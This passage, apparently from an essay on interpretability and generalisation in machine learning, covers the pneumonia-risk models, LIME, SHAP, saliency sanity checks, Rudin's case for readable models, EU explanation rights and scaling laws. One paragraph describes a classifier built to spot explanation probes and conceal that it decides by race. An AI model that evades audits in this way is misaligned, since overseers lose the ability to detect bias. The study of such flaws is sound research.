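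The pattern was real. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana's slides for *Transparent ML* (2017) add that people with asthma often seek care sooner. But the model was meant to help decide who needed to be in hospital. If doctors had followed the rule and sent asthma patients home, they would have removed the care that had lowered the risk.

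Ambrosino and colleagues had already warned about the general problem. Everyone in their data had been in hospital, so any model trained on it relied on the assumption that a patient at low risk in hospital would be at no greater risk at home. They planned to check this assumption with data that included outpatients.

Nobody found the asthma rule inside the neural network, but the team reasoned that the network must have learned the pattern because the rule learner had. They knew of several possible repairs, such as removing asthma from the data and retraining the network, but decided against using it on patients because they couldn't tell what else might need repair. For example, pregnant women might also have received especially intensive treatment, and the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma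 pattern, but anyone could find the weight for asthma and change it.

They could have tested the network for asthma by switching that input on and off and comparing the predictions. But this test only finds problems that somebody has thought to look for, and they were worried about the others. They seem to have been right to worry. When Caruana and his colleagues trained a readable model on the old data in 2015, it rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective too, probably because these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. In a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said he believed the 1990s network had learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. The team had missed them because the rule learner had produced no rules about either.

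### A model that doctors can read and correct

The 2015 model adds up separate contributions to a patient's risk, one for each feature and a few for pairs of features:

score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + g(age, cancer) + …

Training sets the shape of each function, and people can inspect it as a graph or, for a pair of inputs, as a coloured grid. The model turns the total score into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)). A baseline of about −2.2 gives a risk of 10%. Being 86 adds roughly 0.35, which brings the risk to about 14%. A fever above 41.5 °C adds at least one point, enough on its own to raise the risk from 10% to about 23%. The graph for asthma slopes the wrong way, and a doctor can flatten it or redraw it without changing the others.

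This model had an AUC of 0.857 on the pneumonia data. Logistic regression had 0.843, and random forests, which combine many decision trees, had 0.846. The published table doesn't include a neural network, but a lead of 0.02 over logistic regression would have put the old networks at about the same level as the readable model. For this problem, at least, choosing a readable model meant giving up little or no accuracy.

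People could read the model's graphs and still not know why the risk changed. The risk jumps at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump, through changes in insurance or activity, but they couldn't rule out chance or another variable. The model describes only correlations, so people have to work out the causes themselves. In the terms used for the small network that never saw two 1s together, the asthma graph is part of an explanation by mechanism. The account of intensive care is an explanation by training, and it came from people who knew how hospitals worked.

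The asthma term is correct for some purposes. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana notes that the unrepaired model suits health insurers, because they want to predict what will happen to patients who get the usual care, and asthma patients did well under that care. But the model needs repair before anyone uses it to choose the treatment.

Models also get harder to read as they grow. The same team built a model to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days. It was almost exactly as accurate as the best unreadable method they tried, but it had more than 4,000 terms. For each of three patients, they showed only the six largest contributions to the risk. A doctor could use such a list to question a single prediction, but a bad pattern among the thousands of other terms could easily go unnoticed.

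### Explaining a decision from outside the model

Most people who want reasons for a neural network's decision have no readable version of the network. They can use a post hoc explanation, generated after the output by either a separate method or the system itself. Language models can describe their own reasoning, but the description may not match the actual computation. Most separate methods identify which parts of the input affected the output.

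One of the best known is LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). It treats the model as a black box and requires only that somebody can run it. To explain one output, it goes through these steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that people recognise, such as the words of an email or patches of a photograph.
2. Make many copies of the input with randomly chosen parts removed.
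3. Run the model on every copy and record the outputs.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a simple formula that adds up one number for each part still present. Errors on the copies with larger weights count for more.
6. Report the parts with the largest numbers as the explanation.

The network with two middle units, whose output is 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1, is small enough for us to try this by hand. Suppose we want to know why the output is 0 when both inputs are 1. Removing either input (setting it to 0) gives an output of 1, and removing both gives 0. We give the original a weight of 1, each copy with one input removed a weight of 1/2, and the copy with both removed a weight of 1/4. The best-fitting formula is then 0.89 − 0.33x1 − 0.33x2.

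This is partly right. Each input counts against an output of 1 here, since removing either one raises the output. But the formula also predicts 0.89 when both are removed, and the actual output is 0. The explanation also depends on the weights. If all four cases count equally, the best fit is a constant 0.5, which would mean that neither input matters.

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It adds the features one at a time, measures how much each one changes the output, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order. In our network, whichever input comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second returns it to 0, so each input's average is zero.

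For images, researchers often draw a heat map, or saliency map, in which the most influential pixels have the strongest colours. A simple way to make one is to calculate the slope of the network's score for "horse" with respect to every pixel. The slope measures how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust weights, but here the weights stay fixed. Other methods divide the final score among the units of the previous layer, then repeat this layer by layer until every pixel has a share. In our network, if we raise one input slightly above 1, h1 and h2 each rise by the same amount as the input. The output adds h1 once and subtracts h2 twice, so the slope is −1.

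| Method | What it measures | Result for each input |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | the effect of a slight increase | −1 |
| LIME, with the first set of weights | the best simple formula for nearby cases | −0.33 |
| SHAP | the average effect over all orders of adding inputs | 0 |

These calculations are all correct, but they measure different things. People who see them labeled only as "the importance of each input" could easily take them for competing answers to the same question. This network is small enough that we can look at the mechanism and see what each number leaves out. We can't do this with a large network, which is why people use these methods.

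Even so, they can reveal serious faults. Ribeiro and his colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on photographs in which all the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies didn't. They showed ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, to 27 students who had studied machine learning, and 10 of the students trusted it. After they saw LIME's explanations, which picked out the snow, only 3 did.

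### Testing the explanations

Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues reported a less artificial example in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). The title refers to a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually reacting to the posture of his questioners. The image classifier they studied was of an older type than deep networks, but it recognised horses about as well as a deep network did. For some photographs, though, the heat map was brightest on a small line of text in the corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection carried this text, which gave the source of the photograph.

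The researchers then removed the tag from a picture of a horse, and the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. This was much better evidence than the heat map alone, because it showed what happened when they changed the supposed cause. Ordinary testing had missed the problem because the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures and had the same tags.

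Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* describes a similar discovery by Dhruv Batra's group at Virginia Tech. Their network examined one small patch of a picture at a time, so they could follow where it looked. To determine whether a window had drapes, it started at the bottom of the picture and stopped if it found a bed. In its training pictures, the windows with drapes were apparently often in bedrooms.

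Heat maps had helped to catch a bad classifier, but in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues questioned whether the maps show what a network has learned. If they do, they should change when that learning is destroyed. The researchers replaced the weights of a trained image network with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working backwards. With some methods, notably guided backpropagation, the maps hardly changed even though the network could no longer recognise anything.

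The unchanged maps looked much like the output of a simple program that finds edges. This helps explain why people had found them convincing, because the outline of a bird looks like a good reason to answer "bird", whether or not the network used it. Plain slope maps and those from a popular method called Grad-CAM passed the test, because they changed when the weights did.

Later work has added reasons for caution. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built a classifier that decided by race on records of real people. LIME and SHAP test a model on altered records, which often look unrealistic, so the classifier was designed to detect such records and use a harmless feature instead. The explanations then often named the harmless feature. In 2024, Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a family of methods that includes SHAP can do no better than guessing at inferring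 how a model would respond to a change in a feature.

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, ask what an explanation would have to achieve to be trustworthy. Usually it can't be checked against what really produced the output, because people who knew that wouldn't need the explanation. Schuster and Boge therefore propose checking for consistency, in two stages.

The first stage concerns a single method. It should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones. If z is an input together with the model's output, X(z) is the explanation, and d′ and d measure distances between cases and between explanations, they require that

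- if d′(z₁, z₂) < ε, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < δ
- if d′(z₁, z₂) > ε′, then d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) > δ′

where people choose the limits to suit the situation. The same conditions apply to whole models in place of single cases. A method that produced the same picture every time would meet the first condition perfectly, and the second is there to exclude it. Since two different cases may sometimes deserve the same explanation, Schuster and Boge allow a weaker version in which this is merely unlikely.

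Methods that pass go on to the second stage, where several of them must agree about the same case or model, but not when the cases or models differ. Schuster and Boge cite work in which LIME and SHAP rarely agreed. They also report a comparison in which no method fully met the condition about similar cases, although methods based on slopes did better than those that treat the model as a black box. In another experiment, adding a constant to the input data changed several kinds of heat map while the network's predictions stayed the same. Schuster and Boge count Adebayo's result as a failure of most heat maps to distinguish different models, which is a little harsher than the original findings.

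The criteria seem useful for rejecting explanations, but it is harder to know what passing them would prove. Several methods could share an error, and Schuster and Boge accept that consistency doesn't guarantee correctness. Their paper contains no experiments, and they leave it to later work to test how well passing predicts correctness when the correct explanation is known. The agreement test also applies only to methods with the same goal, and methods described as measuring importance can have different goals without anyone noticing, as the two-unit network shows.

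### Rudin's argument for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that when the stakes are high, people should use readable models instead of trying to explain black boxes. If an explanation matched a model perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the black box. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, a defendant or patient who receives an explanation can't tell whether theirs is among the other 10%.

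She also doubted that heat maps explain much even when they are accurate, because they show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In her example, the map explaining why a picture might show a Siberian husky is almost the same as the map explaining why the same picture might show a flute. She had told Nautilus in 2016 that a complex model can have many explanations, and asked, "Do you just pick the one you 'want' to be correct?"

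All of this would matter less if readable models were much worse at the task. Rudin denies that they have to be, at least when the data consist of meaningful facts about people. One of her examples is a rival to COMPAS, the secret program for predicting reoffending. Her group's method produced a short list of rules that predicts an arrest within two years if

- the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, or
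- the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, or
- the defendant has more than three prior offences.

Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from Florida, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which can draw on more than 130 items of information. A judge could see at once how the list treats a defendant, and a defendant could object to a mistake in the record or to the use of age and sex. Rudin's more general reason for optimism is that a dataset often allows many models with nearly the same accuracy, so there is a good chance that at least one is readable, which makes it worth looking for one.

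The pneumonia model fits her argument well, but some people who choose readable models do give up accuracy. Dmitry Malioutov, a researcher at IBM, offered an insurance company a neural network and a less accurate rule-based model, and according to Nautilus the company chose the rules, although every percentage point mattered to it. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper (2005) stressed the importance of the highest possible predictive performance. Pneumonia is so common that even a small improvement could affect many patients, so a doctor who gives up that improvement for readability needs some reason to think that readability will prevent more harm.

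A more serious objection is that no readable model matches neural networks on images or language. The pneumonia data described each patient by 46 features that medical experts had selected, such as age and blood pressure, and each feature means something on its own. A photograph consists of brightness values for many thousands of pixels, none of which means anything by itself. A short list of rules could include "has a beak", but at present it would need a neural network to find the beak.

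Rudin's group has tried to reduce this gap. In *This Looks Like That* (2019), Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues described a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of pictures from its training data. It can show that it matched the bird's head to that of a clay-coloured sparrow. It was about as accurate as ordinary networks of the same type. But a neural network still calculates how similar the two heads are, so people can see which parts it matched without knowing why they counted as similar. Nobody has built a readable system that is nearly as capable as a large language model.

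The objection therefore holds for images and language, but it does little to justify an opaque model that decides on bail or loans from a table of facts. In those cases, it seems reasonable to expect anyone who wants to use a black box to show that they looked for a readable model and found it worse. For a task such as reading X-rays, people may have to choose between an opaque system and none, and then much of the justification for using the system has to come from a good record of results.

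### What European law requires

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018. It gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain decisions a computer makes about them without real human involvement. Nautilus described the plan for a "right to explanation" in 2016 and pointed out that the legislators hadn't said exactly what transparency meant.

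The EU Court of Justice gave a partial answer on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her credit automatically and found it insufficient. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

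This excludes a list of weights, which would be the easiest thing to disclose about a neural network. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data about her would have changed the result. A company could find this out even for a completely opaque model by changing the data and running the model again, much as LIME does. The answer could be accurate and still leave out something important. A pneumonia patient with asthma could learn that the network would have rated the risk higher without the asthma, but not that the low rating came from intensive care.

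The Court also ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law can't automatically rule out access whenever a trade secret is involved. Loomis, in the American case, had no comparable procedure for finding out how COMPAS had calculated his scores.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when people base a decision on a system's output. Article 86 covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk in Annex III, including many in hiring, credit, education and policing. If such a decision has legal or similarly serious effects, and the person affected thinks it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the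 main elements of the decision. The organisation will often have bought the system from someone else, so it may have to explain the role of a model it can't inspect. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. But an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III until 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so one could argue that the right already applies. Since the right covers only these high-risk uses, however, it is safer to assume it applies from December 2027.

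## From 2012: why trained networks succeed before anyone can explain them

Until about 2012, researchers who wanted a program to recognise objects in photographs usually decided in advance what it should measure, such as the directions of the edges in each part of the picture. In training, the program learned only how to turn those measurements into a label. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories and could make five guesses per photograph. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network with about 60 million weights, trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs. All five of its guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the test pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on measurements that people had designed. The result counted against the footnote in Minsky's 1961 paper,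 where he expected that networks modelled on the brain would never rival deliberately designed programs at solving problems.

The three researchers displayed the weights of the units that receive the pixels as images. Many of these units respond to edges at a particular angle or to patches of a particular colour, although nobody had programmed the network to detect edges. People could recognise these detectors because they had been building similar ones by hand for years, but they had nothing similar to compare with the units in the later layers.

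Scientific American's *Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI* describes Deep Patient, a network that Joel Dudley's group at Mount Sinai in New York trained on 12 years of records from 700,000 patients. Dudley said it could predict 90 diseases with very high accuracy, and that the group had never consulted an expert on any of them. He couldn't find out why it made a particular prediction. The best he could do was look for clusters of patients with the same diagnosis and work out what they had in common.

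### Selection without a designer

Training changes a network's weights to lower its error. This doesn't require anyone to know how to solve the task, so a network can gain an ability that none of its designers understand.

Training a network is like natural selection in that only the results count. Eyes focused light for hundreds of millions of years before anyone knew any optics, because animals with slightly better eyes tended to leave more offspring. In both processes, a mechanism that people could easily follow has no advantage over a tangled one that works equally well, so we shouldn't expect either to produce readable mechanisms.

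The comparison with evolution fails in some important ways, though. Mutations occur whether or not they would help, and selection then removes most of the harmful ones. Training calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the error, then moves all the weights at once. Genetic programming, which makes random alterations, is much closer to natural selection. Evolution also works on populations that breed, while training usually improves a single network. Nobody set evolution a target, but developers choose the error measure, the examples and the layout of the network, so they can usually say what they trained it to do, even if they can't say how it does it.

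Selection by training is a very general explanation of why a network does well on its training examples. It would be enough if we only used networks on those examples.

### A move that nobody had taught

AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, played the champion Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016. On its 37th move in the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals rarely play at that stage. Some commentators thought it was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply and lost the game, and later the match, 4–1.

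People can partly explain how AlphaGo chose move 37. Its developers trained one network on about 30 million positions from human games to estimate which move a human would make, then improved it by having the program play against itself. They trained another network to estimate who would win from a given position. During a game, the program used both networks to search many possible continuations. According to the developers, it estimated the chance that a human would play move 37 at about one in 10,000. The search must therefore have rated the move highly even though hardly any human would consider it.

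This is a coarse explanation by mechanism, because it doesn't tell us which features of the later positions led the network to rate them so highly. Scientific American quotes the robot ethicist Alan Winfield on a move from the match that baffled everyone watching, presumably this one: "We still can't explain it." Go players have since found good reasons for the move, such as the influence it gave AlphaGo over the centre of the board. But like the reasons Clancey supplied for MYCIN's rules, these help people see why the move was good without showing how the program arrived at it.

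Lee's games were new to AlphaGo, as the test photographs were to the ImageNet network. Selecting a network for its success on past cases doesn't by itself explain its success on new ones. When the small network's training data left out the case of two 1s together, every value of the weight v fitted that data perfectly, but nearly all of them gave the wrong answer in the missing case.

### What the classical guarantee says

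Statisticians have long had an answer to the question of when success on examples carries over to new cases. Suppose somebody fixes a list of N possible functions before seeing any data, and then draws n examples at random from the same source as the new cases. With a probability of at least 95%, every function on the list satisfies

error on new cases ≤ error on the examples + √((ln N + ln 20) / 2n)

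A single function is unlikely to do much better on a large random sample than on new cases. But in a long list of functions, a bad one may do well on the sample by luck, and the term ln N allows for this. With 1,000 functions and 50,000 examples, the square root is 0.01, so whichever function training picks will probably do at most one percentage point worse on new cases than on the examples.

A network with 1,649,402 weights, each stored in 32 bits, can represent up to 2 to the power of 52.8 million functions. With the same 50,000 examples, the square root is about 19, or 1,900 percentage points. Since no error rate can exceed 100%, the guarantee is useless.

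Better versions of the theory measure the capacity of the whole collection of functions, roughly its ability to fit any labels at all, rather than counting the functions. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain that a guarantee of this kind exists only if the capacity is finite, and gets stronger as the capacity shrinks. They also describe a natural defence of the theory for neural networks. A network may be able to represent an enormous number of functions, but perhaps training can reach only a small, well-behaved part of them. If so, the relevant capacity would be much smaller than the number of weights suggests.

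### Networks trained on random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) described an experiment that made this defence very hard to maintain. They trained standard networks on CIFAR10, a collection of small, correctly labelled photographs in ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Then they gave every training picture a random label, so that there was nothing to learn, and trained the same networks again with the same settings.

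| Network | Labels | Accuracy on training pictures | Accuracy on test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, designed for images | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Plain network with three middle layers | true | 100% | 52.39% |
| Plain network | random | 100% | 10.48% |

Surprisingly, the networks trained on random labels fitted the training pictures perfectly, although on the test pictures they did about as well as guessing, which gives 10%. The small Inception network has 1,649,402 weights, about 33 for each training picture. Training on random labels took longer only by a small constant factor.

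The result also held on a much larger collection, ImageNet, which has almost 1.3 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. A larger network learned the random labels of 95.2% of the pictures, even though Zhang and colleagues hadn't adjusted any settings to help it. They also replaced the CIFAR10 pictures with random pixels, and the network fitted those too. It started fitting them sooner than it had real pictures with random labels, possibly because images of random pixels differ from one another more than, say, two photographs of cats do.

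So training can reach functions that fit practically any labels, which means the capacity that matters is very large after all. A guarantee based on capacity is the same for true and random labels, because the network, the pictures and the training procedure are the same. The small Inception network did 14 points worse on test pictures than on training pictures when trained with true labels, and 90 points worse when trained with random ones. Any guarantee that covers both cases must allow for a 90-point gap, so it gives no reason to expect a gap of only 14.

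Another possible explanation was regularisation, the use of measures that discourage a network from fitting chance patterns in its data, such as a penalty on large weights or training on randomly cropped copies of the pictures. The figures in the table are from networks trained without either measure. Using both raised the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%. That gain is useful, but the network was already accurate without them, so regularisation can't be the main reason it generalises.

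The experiment leaves open the possibility that generalisation can be explained. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, it shows that guarantees based only on a network's layout are usually too weak, and that a useful one must also take account of factors such as the data, the sizes of the weights or the behaviour of the training procedure. The comparison between the two networks in the table suggests the same. Both fitted the true labels perfectly, but one was right about 86% of the test pictures and the other about 52%, so a perfect fit to the training data is very weak evidence of how well a network will generalise.

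### Why a larger network can make fewer mistakes

Statistics students used to learn that there is a best size for a model. One that is too small misses real patterns, and one that is too large also fits the noise, so error on new cases should fall and then rise as the model grows. In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to a different pattern, which they called double descent. Test error often rises to a peak at about the size where the model can just fit all its training data, and then falls again as the model keeps growing, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces double descent back to at least 1989.

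A small example shows how the peak and the second fall can arise. Suppose a program estimates the temperature by multiplying each thermometer's reading by a weight and adding the results. Its only training example is a day when the temperature was 10 degrees. With no thermometers, the program always outputs 0, which is 10 degrees off for that day.

Suppose the program has one thermometer, which was faulty that day and read 1 instead of 10. The only weight that fits is 10. If the temperature is 10 again the next day and the thermometer reads 12, the program predicts 120 degrees.

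If three thermometers read 1, 12 and 8 on the first day, infinitely many sets of weights fit. If training starts with all the weights at zero, each step changes a weight in proportion to its thermometer's reading, so the weights stay in the ratio 1:12:8 and end up at about 0.05, 0.57 and 0.38. If the thermometers read 12, 9 and 11 the next day, the program predicts 9.95 degrees.

The error went from 10 to 110 to almost nothing as the model grew. At the peak, the model had just enough freedom to fit the data, and only by giving a bad reading a very large weight. The extra thermometers gave it other ways to fit, though not all of them were good. Weights of 10, 0 and 0 also fit the first day perfectly and would again predict 120. The larger model did better because training happened to find a solution with small weights. Zhang and colleagues show that when a model just adds up weighted inputs,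 as this one does, training from zero finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights among all those that fit the data.

For such models and a few related kinds, mathematicians can derive the whole double-descent curve. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes the situation as more complex for ordinary deep networks, where the peak doesn't always appear. In the experiments in *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024), wrong labels in the training data made the peak stronger, and *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) explains why a suitable amount of regularisation can flatten or remove it. Some evidence from other kinds of model is also in dispute. Sterkenburg and colleagues mention work by Alicia Curth and others, who found that for several of these models the second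 fall disappears and the results fit the old curve if one measures model size properly. That work didn't cover deep networks.

Double descent is also less relevant to chatbots than its fame suggests. Many language models have fewer weights than pieces of text in their training data, as Wilson points out, so they may never get past the peak. The curve does show that the number of weights is a poor guide to whether a model will generalise.

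### A preference for simple solutions

If many sets of weights fit the data, perhaps training succeeds because it tends to pick a simple one. Wilson thinks this tendency explains both the random-label result and double descent. In his view, neither is unique to neural networks, and decades-old theory already covered both.

His main example is a curve with many terms:

y = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + w₃x³ + …

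Training has to fit the data while keeping the weights small, and the penalty for large weights rises steeply for the higher powers of x. If the points lie on a straight line, the lowest-penalty fit uses only the first two terms and will do well on new points. If the points are pure noise, training uses as many of the higher terms as it needs to fit them. This well-understood model can therefore fit noise perfectly and still generalise when the data has a pattern, just as the networks did.

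The theory he has in mind changes one term in the classical guarantee. Instead of counting N functions equally, the analyst divides a total of 1 among all the functions before seeing the data, giving some larger shares than others. For a function with share P, the term ln N becomes ln(1/P). If simple functions get the large shares, a network that can represent any function can still have a strong guarantee, provided training finds a simple function that fits the data.

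One way to do this is to base the shares on the number of bits needed to describe each function. If a function takes C bits, ln(1/P) is at most about 0.69C + 2 ln C. If a network trained on the 50,000 true labels could be compressed into a file of 2,000 bits, its error on new pictures would probably be at most 12 percentage points above its training error. A network that had fitted the random labels could not be compressed that far, because anyone with the pictures and the network could recover all 50,000 labels, and recording that many random choices among ten categories takes about 166,000 bits. At 166,000 bits, the guarantee would allow a gap of 107 points, so it would correctly guarantee nothing.

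Real networks don't compress as well as my imaginary file, but researchers have got useful guarantees from compression. Wilson cites one for a network with millions of weights, which limits its error on CIFAR10 to at most 16.6% with a probability of at least 95%. He also reports that larger networks often compress into smaller files after training than smaller networks do, which would help to explain why making a network bigger can improve it. He says it is an open question why larger networks compress better.

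The preference for simplicity doesn't seem to depend on gradient descent. Wilson cites experiments in which Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues picked weights at random until a set fitted the training data. The resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. The method would be too slow to use on a large network, but the result suggests that, among sets of weights that fit, those that generalise well may be far more common than those that don't.

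Sterkenburg and colleagues are not satisfied with this kind of answer. The classical theory proves that a small enough collection of functions will generalise, whatever the world is like, but they know of no theorem showing that a simple function is more likely to be right than a complicated one that fits equally well. Simplicity also depends on the language used to describe a function, since one that takes a line in one programming language may take several pages in another. They argue that the word "simple" makes a substantial assumption about the data look like a familiar rule of good method.

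An observation from the 2016 experiments supports them. Zhang and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to fit a simple kind of model that always finds the smallest weights. When they processed the images first, the test error fell from 1.2% to 0.6%, even though the overall size of the weights rose from about 220 to 390, making the solution less simple by that measure.

I think Wilson is right that these results don't refute any existing theory, and the calculation with compressed files shows how a guarantee can distinguish true labels from random ones. But people can calculate such a guarantee only once they have a trained network to compress. It then gives them good reason to expect the network to generalise, but it doesn't explain why a compact function can work for photographs of cats and ships. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several possible reasons, including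 that the world is simple and that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in it, but they don't endorse any of them.

Wilson thinks neural networks differ from other methods mainly in how well they learn which things are similar. Two photographs of faces turned at the same angle may have very different pixels, but a network that has learned to estimate the angle can give them similar values in its later layers. Other methods can learn similarities too, and Wilson says it isn't entirely clear why neural networks do it so efficiently.

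### Whether there will be a theory of training

A group of 14 researchers has made the most confident recent forecast. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect a theory that resembles a branch of physics. It would predict averages over many weights and examples, much as the gas laws predict pressure without following each molecule. They give five kinds of evidence that such a theory is emerging:

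- Mathematicians can solve some simplified networks exactly. In networks without the rule that turns negative totals into zero, for example, training picks up the strongest patterns in the data first and the weaker ones later.
- Networks often become easier to analyse if one imagines them as infinitely wide. This work revealed that a network can learn in two quite different ways. Depending on the scale of its output at the start, its units either develop new features or hardly change at all while the error still falls.
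- Some measurements follow simple laws, even when nobody can follow the individual weights.
- Researchers have learned how to adjust some of the settings of training when they change the size of a network. They can find a good step size on a small, cheap network and use it on a large one.
- Different networks often end up alike. Image generators with different layouts, for example, can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random starting point.

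One of the simple laws concerns the step size. In the one-weight example, where the error was (w − 2)², a step size of 0.25 took the weight smoothly towards 2. With a step size of 1, the weight would jump between 0 and 4 forever, and with anything larger the jumps would grow. Training with a step size s is stable only if the curvature, which measures how sharply the error curves, is below 2/s. Here the curvature is 2, so the step size must be below 1. In a large network, the curvature changes as the weights move. When people train on all the data at once, it typically rises to about 2/s and then stays near that value. Researchers can explain fairly well why it stops there, but not yet why it rises in realistic networks.

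Simon and colleagues write that the main obstacle to a theory is complexity, not opacity. They mean that nothing about training is hidden, because people can record every weight, example and step. Few other sciences have such good access to what they study. But a network can still be opaque to people who have all these records, partly because it is so complex.

The same researchers call present understanding primitive and say that theory plays little part in everyday deep learning, where people still find methods largely by trial and error. They list the preference for simple functions as an open problem because researchers have described it precisely only in very specific settings. Even the claim that different networks end up alike depends a good deal on how one measures similarity. To the complaint that decades of work have produced no theory, they reply that the success of deep learning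 is recent and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. This is a fair reason to keep trying, but people in a field that was never going to succeed could give the same reason. The step-size result is better evidence that the field can succeed, since it already saves people money.

### Predicting the average error

The best-known of the simple laws are the scaling laws, which relate a language model's error to its size and the amount of text used to train it. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published this version in 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

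L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights, and D is the number of pieces of text, each a word or part of one. L is the average error in predicting the next piece. If a model always gave the right piece a probability of p, its error would be −ln p. The first number is an estimate of the error that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow.

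DeepMind had already trained a model called Gopher, with 280 billion weights, on 300 billion pieces of text. The formula gives 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99 for Gopher, and most of the avoidable error came from having too little text. The team then used about the same amount of computation to train a model called Chinchilla, with only 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion pieces of text. For Chinchilla, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. The drop from 1.99 corresponds to raising the typical probability of the right next piece from 13.6% to 14.4%. Despite this seemingly small improvement, Chinchilla did better than Gopher on most of the tasks the team tried.

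The general shape of the law seems more reliable than the exact numbers. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed data from the DeepMind paper in 2024, they got noticeably different constants. Nobody knows why the error follows this kind of law, either. Simon and colleagues say that no existing theory can reliably predict the exponents, here 0.34 and 0.28, from the data and the layout of the network. People have to train a series of smaller models and fit a curve to the results. Kepler's laws of planetary motion similarly gave good predictions before Newton explained why they held.

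### Whether abilities appear suddenly

A scaling law predicts a model's average error over a huge amount of text, but not whether a model with an error of 1.94 will be able to add, translate or write a working program. This matters because not every ability improves as smoothly as the average error does.

Jason Wei and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that many abilities don't improve predictably as models grow. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. On a set of arithmetic problems that included adding three-digit numbers, for example, smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and the score rose sharply at 13 billion weights. In LaMDA, another family of models, the sharp rise didn't come until 68 billion.

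Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often come from how people score the answers. Suppose an answer has five digits and counts only if all of them are right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
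|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

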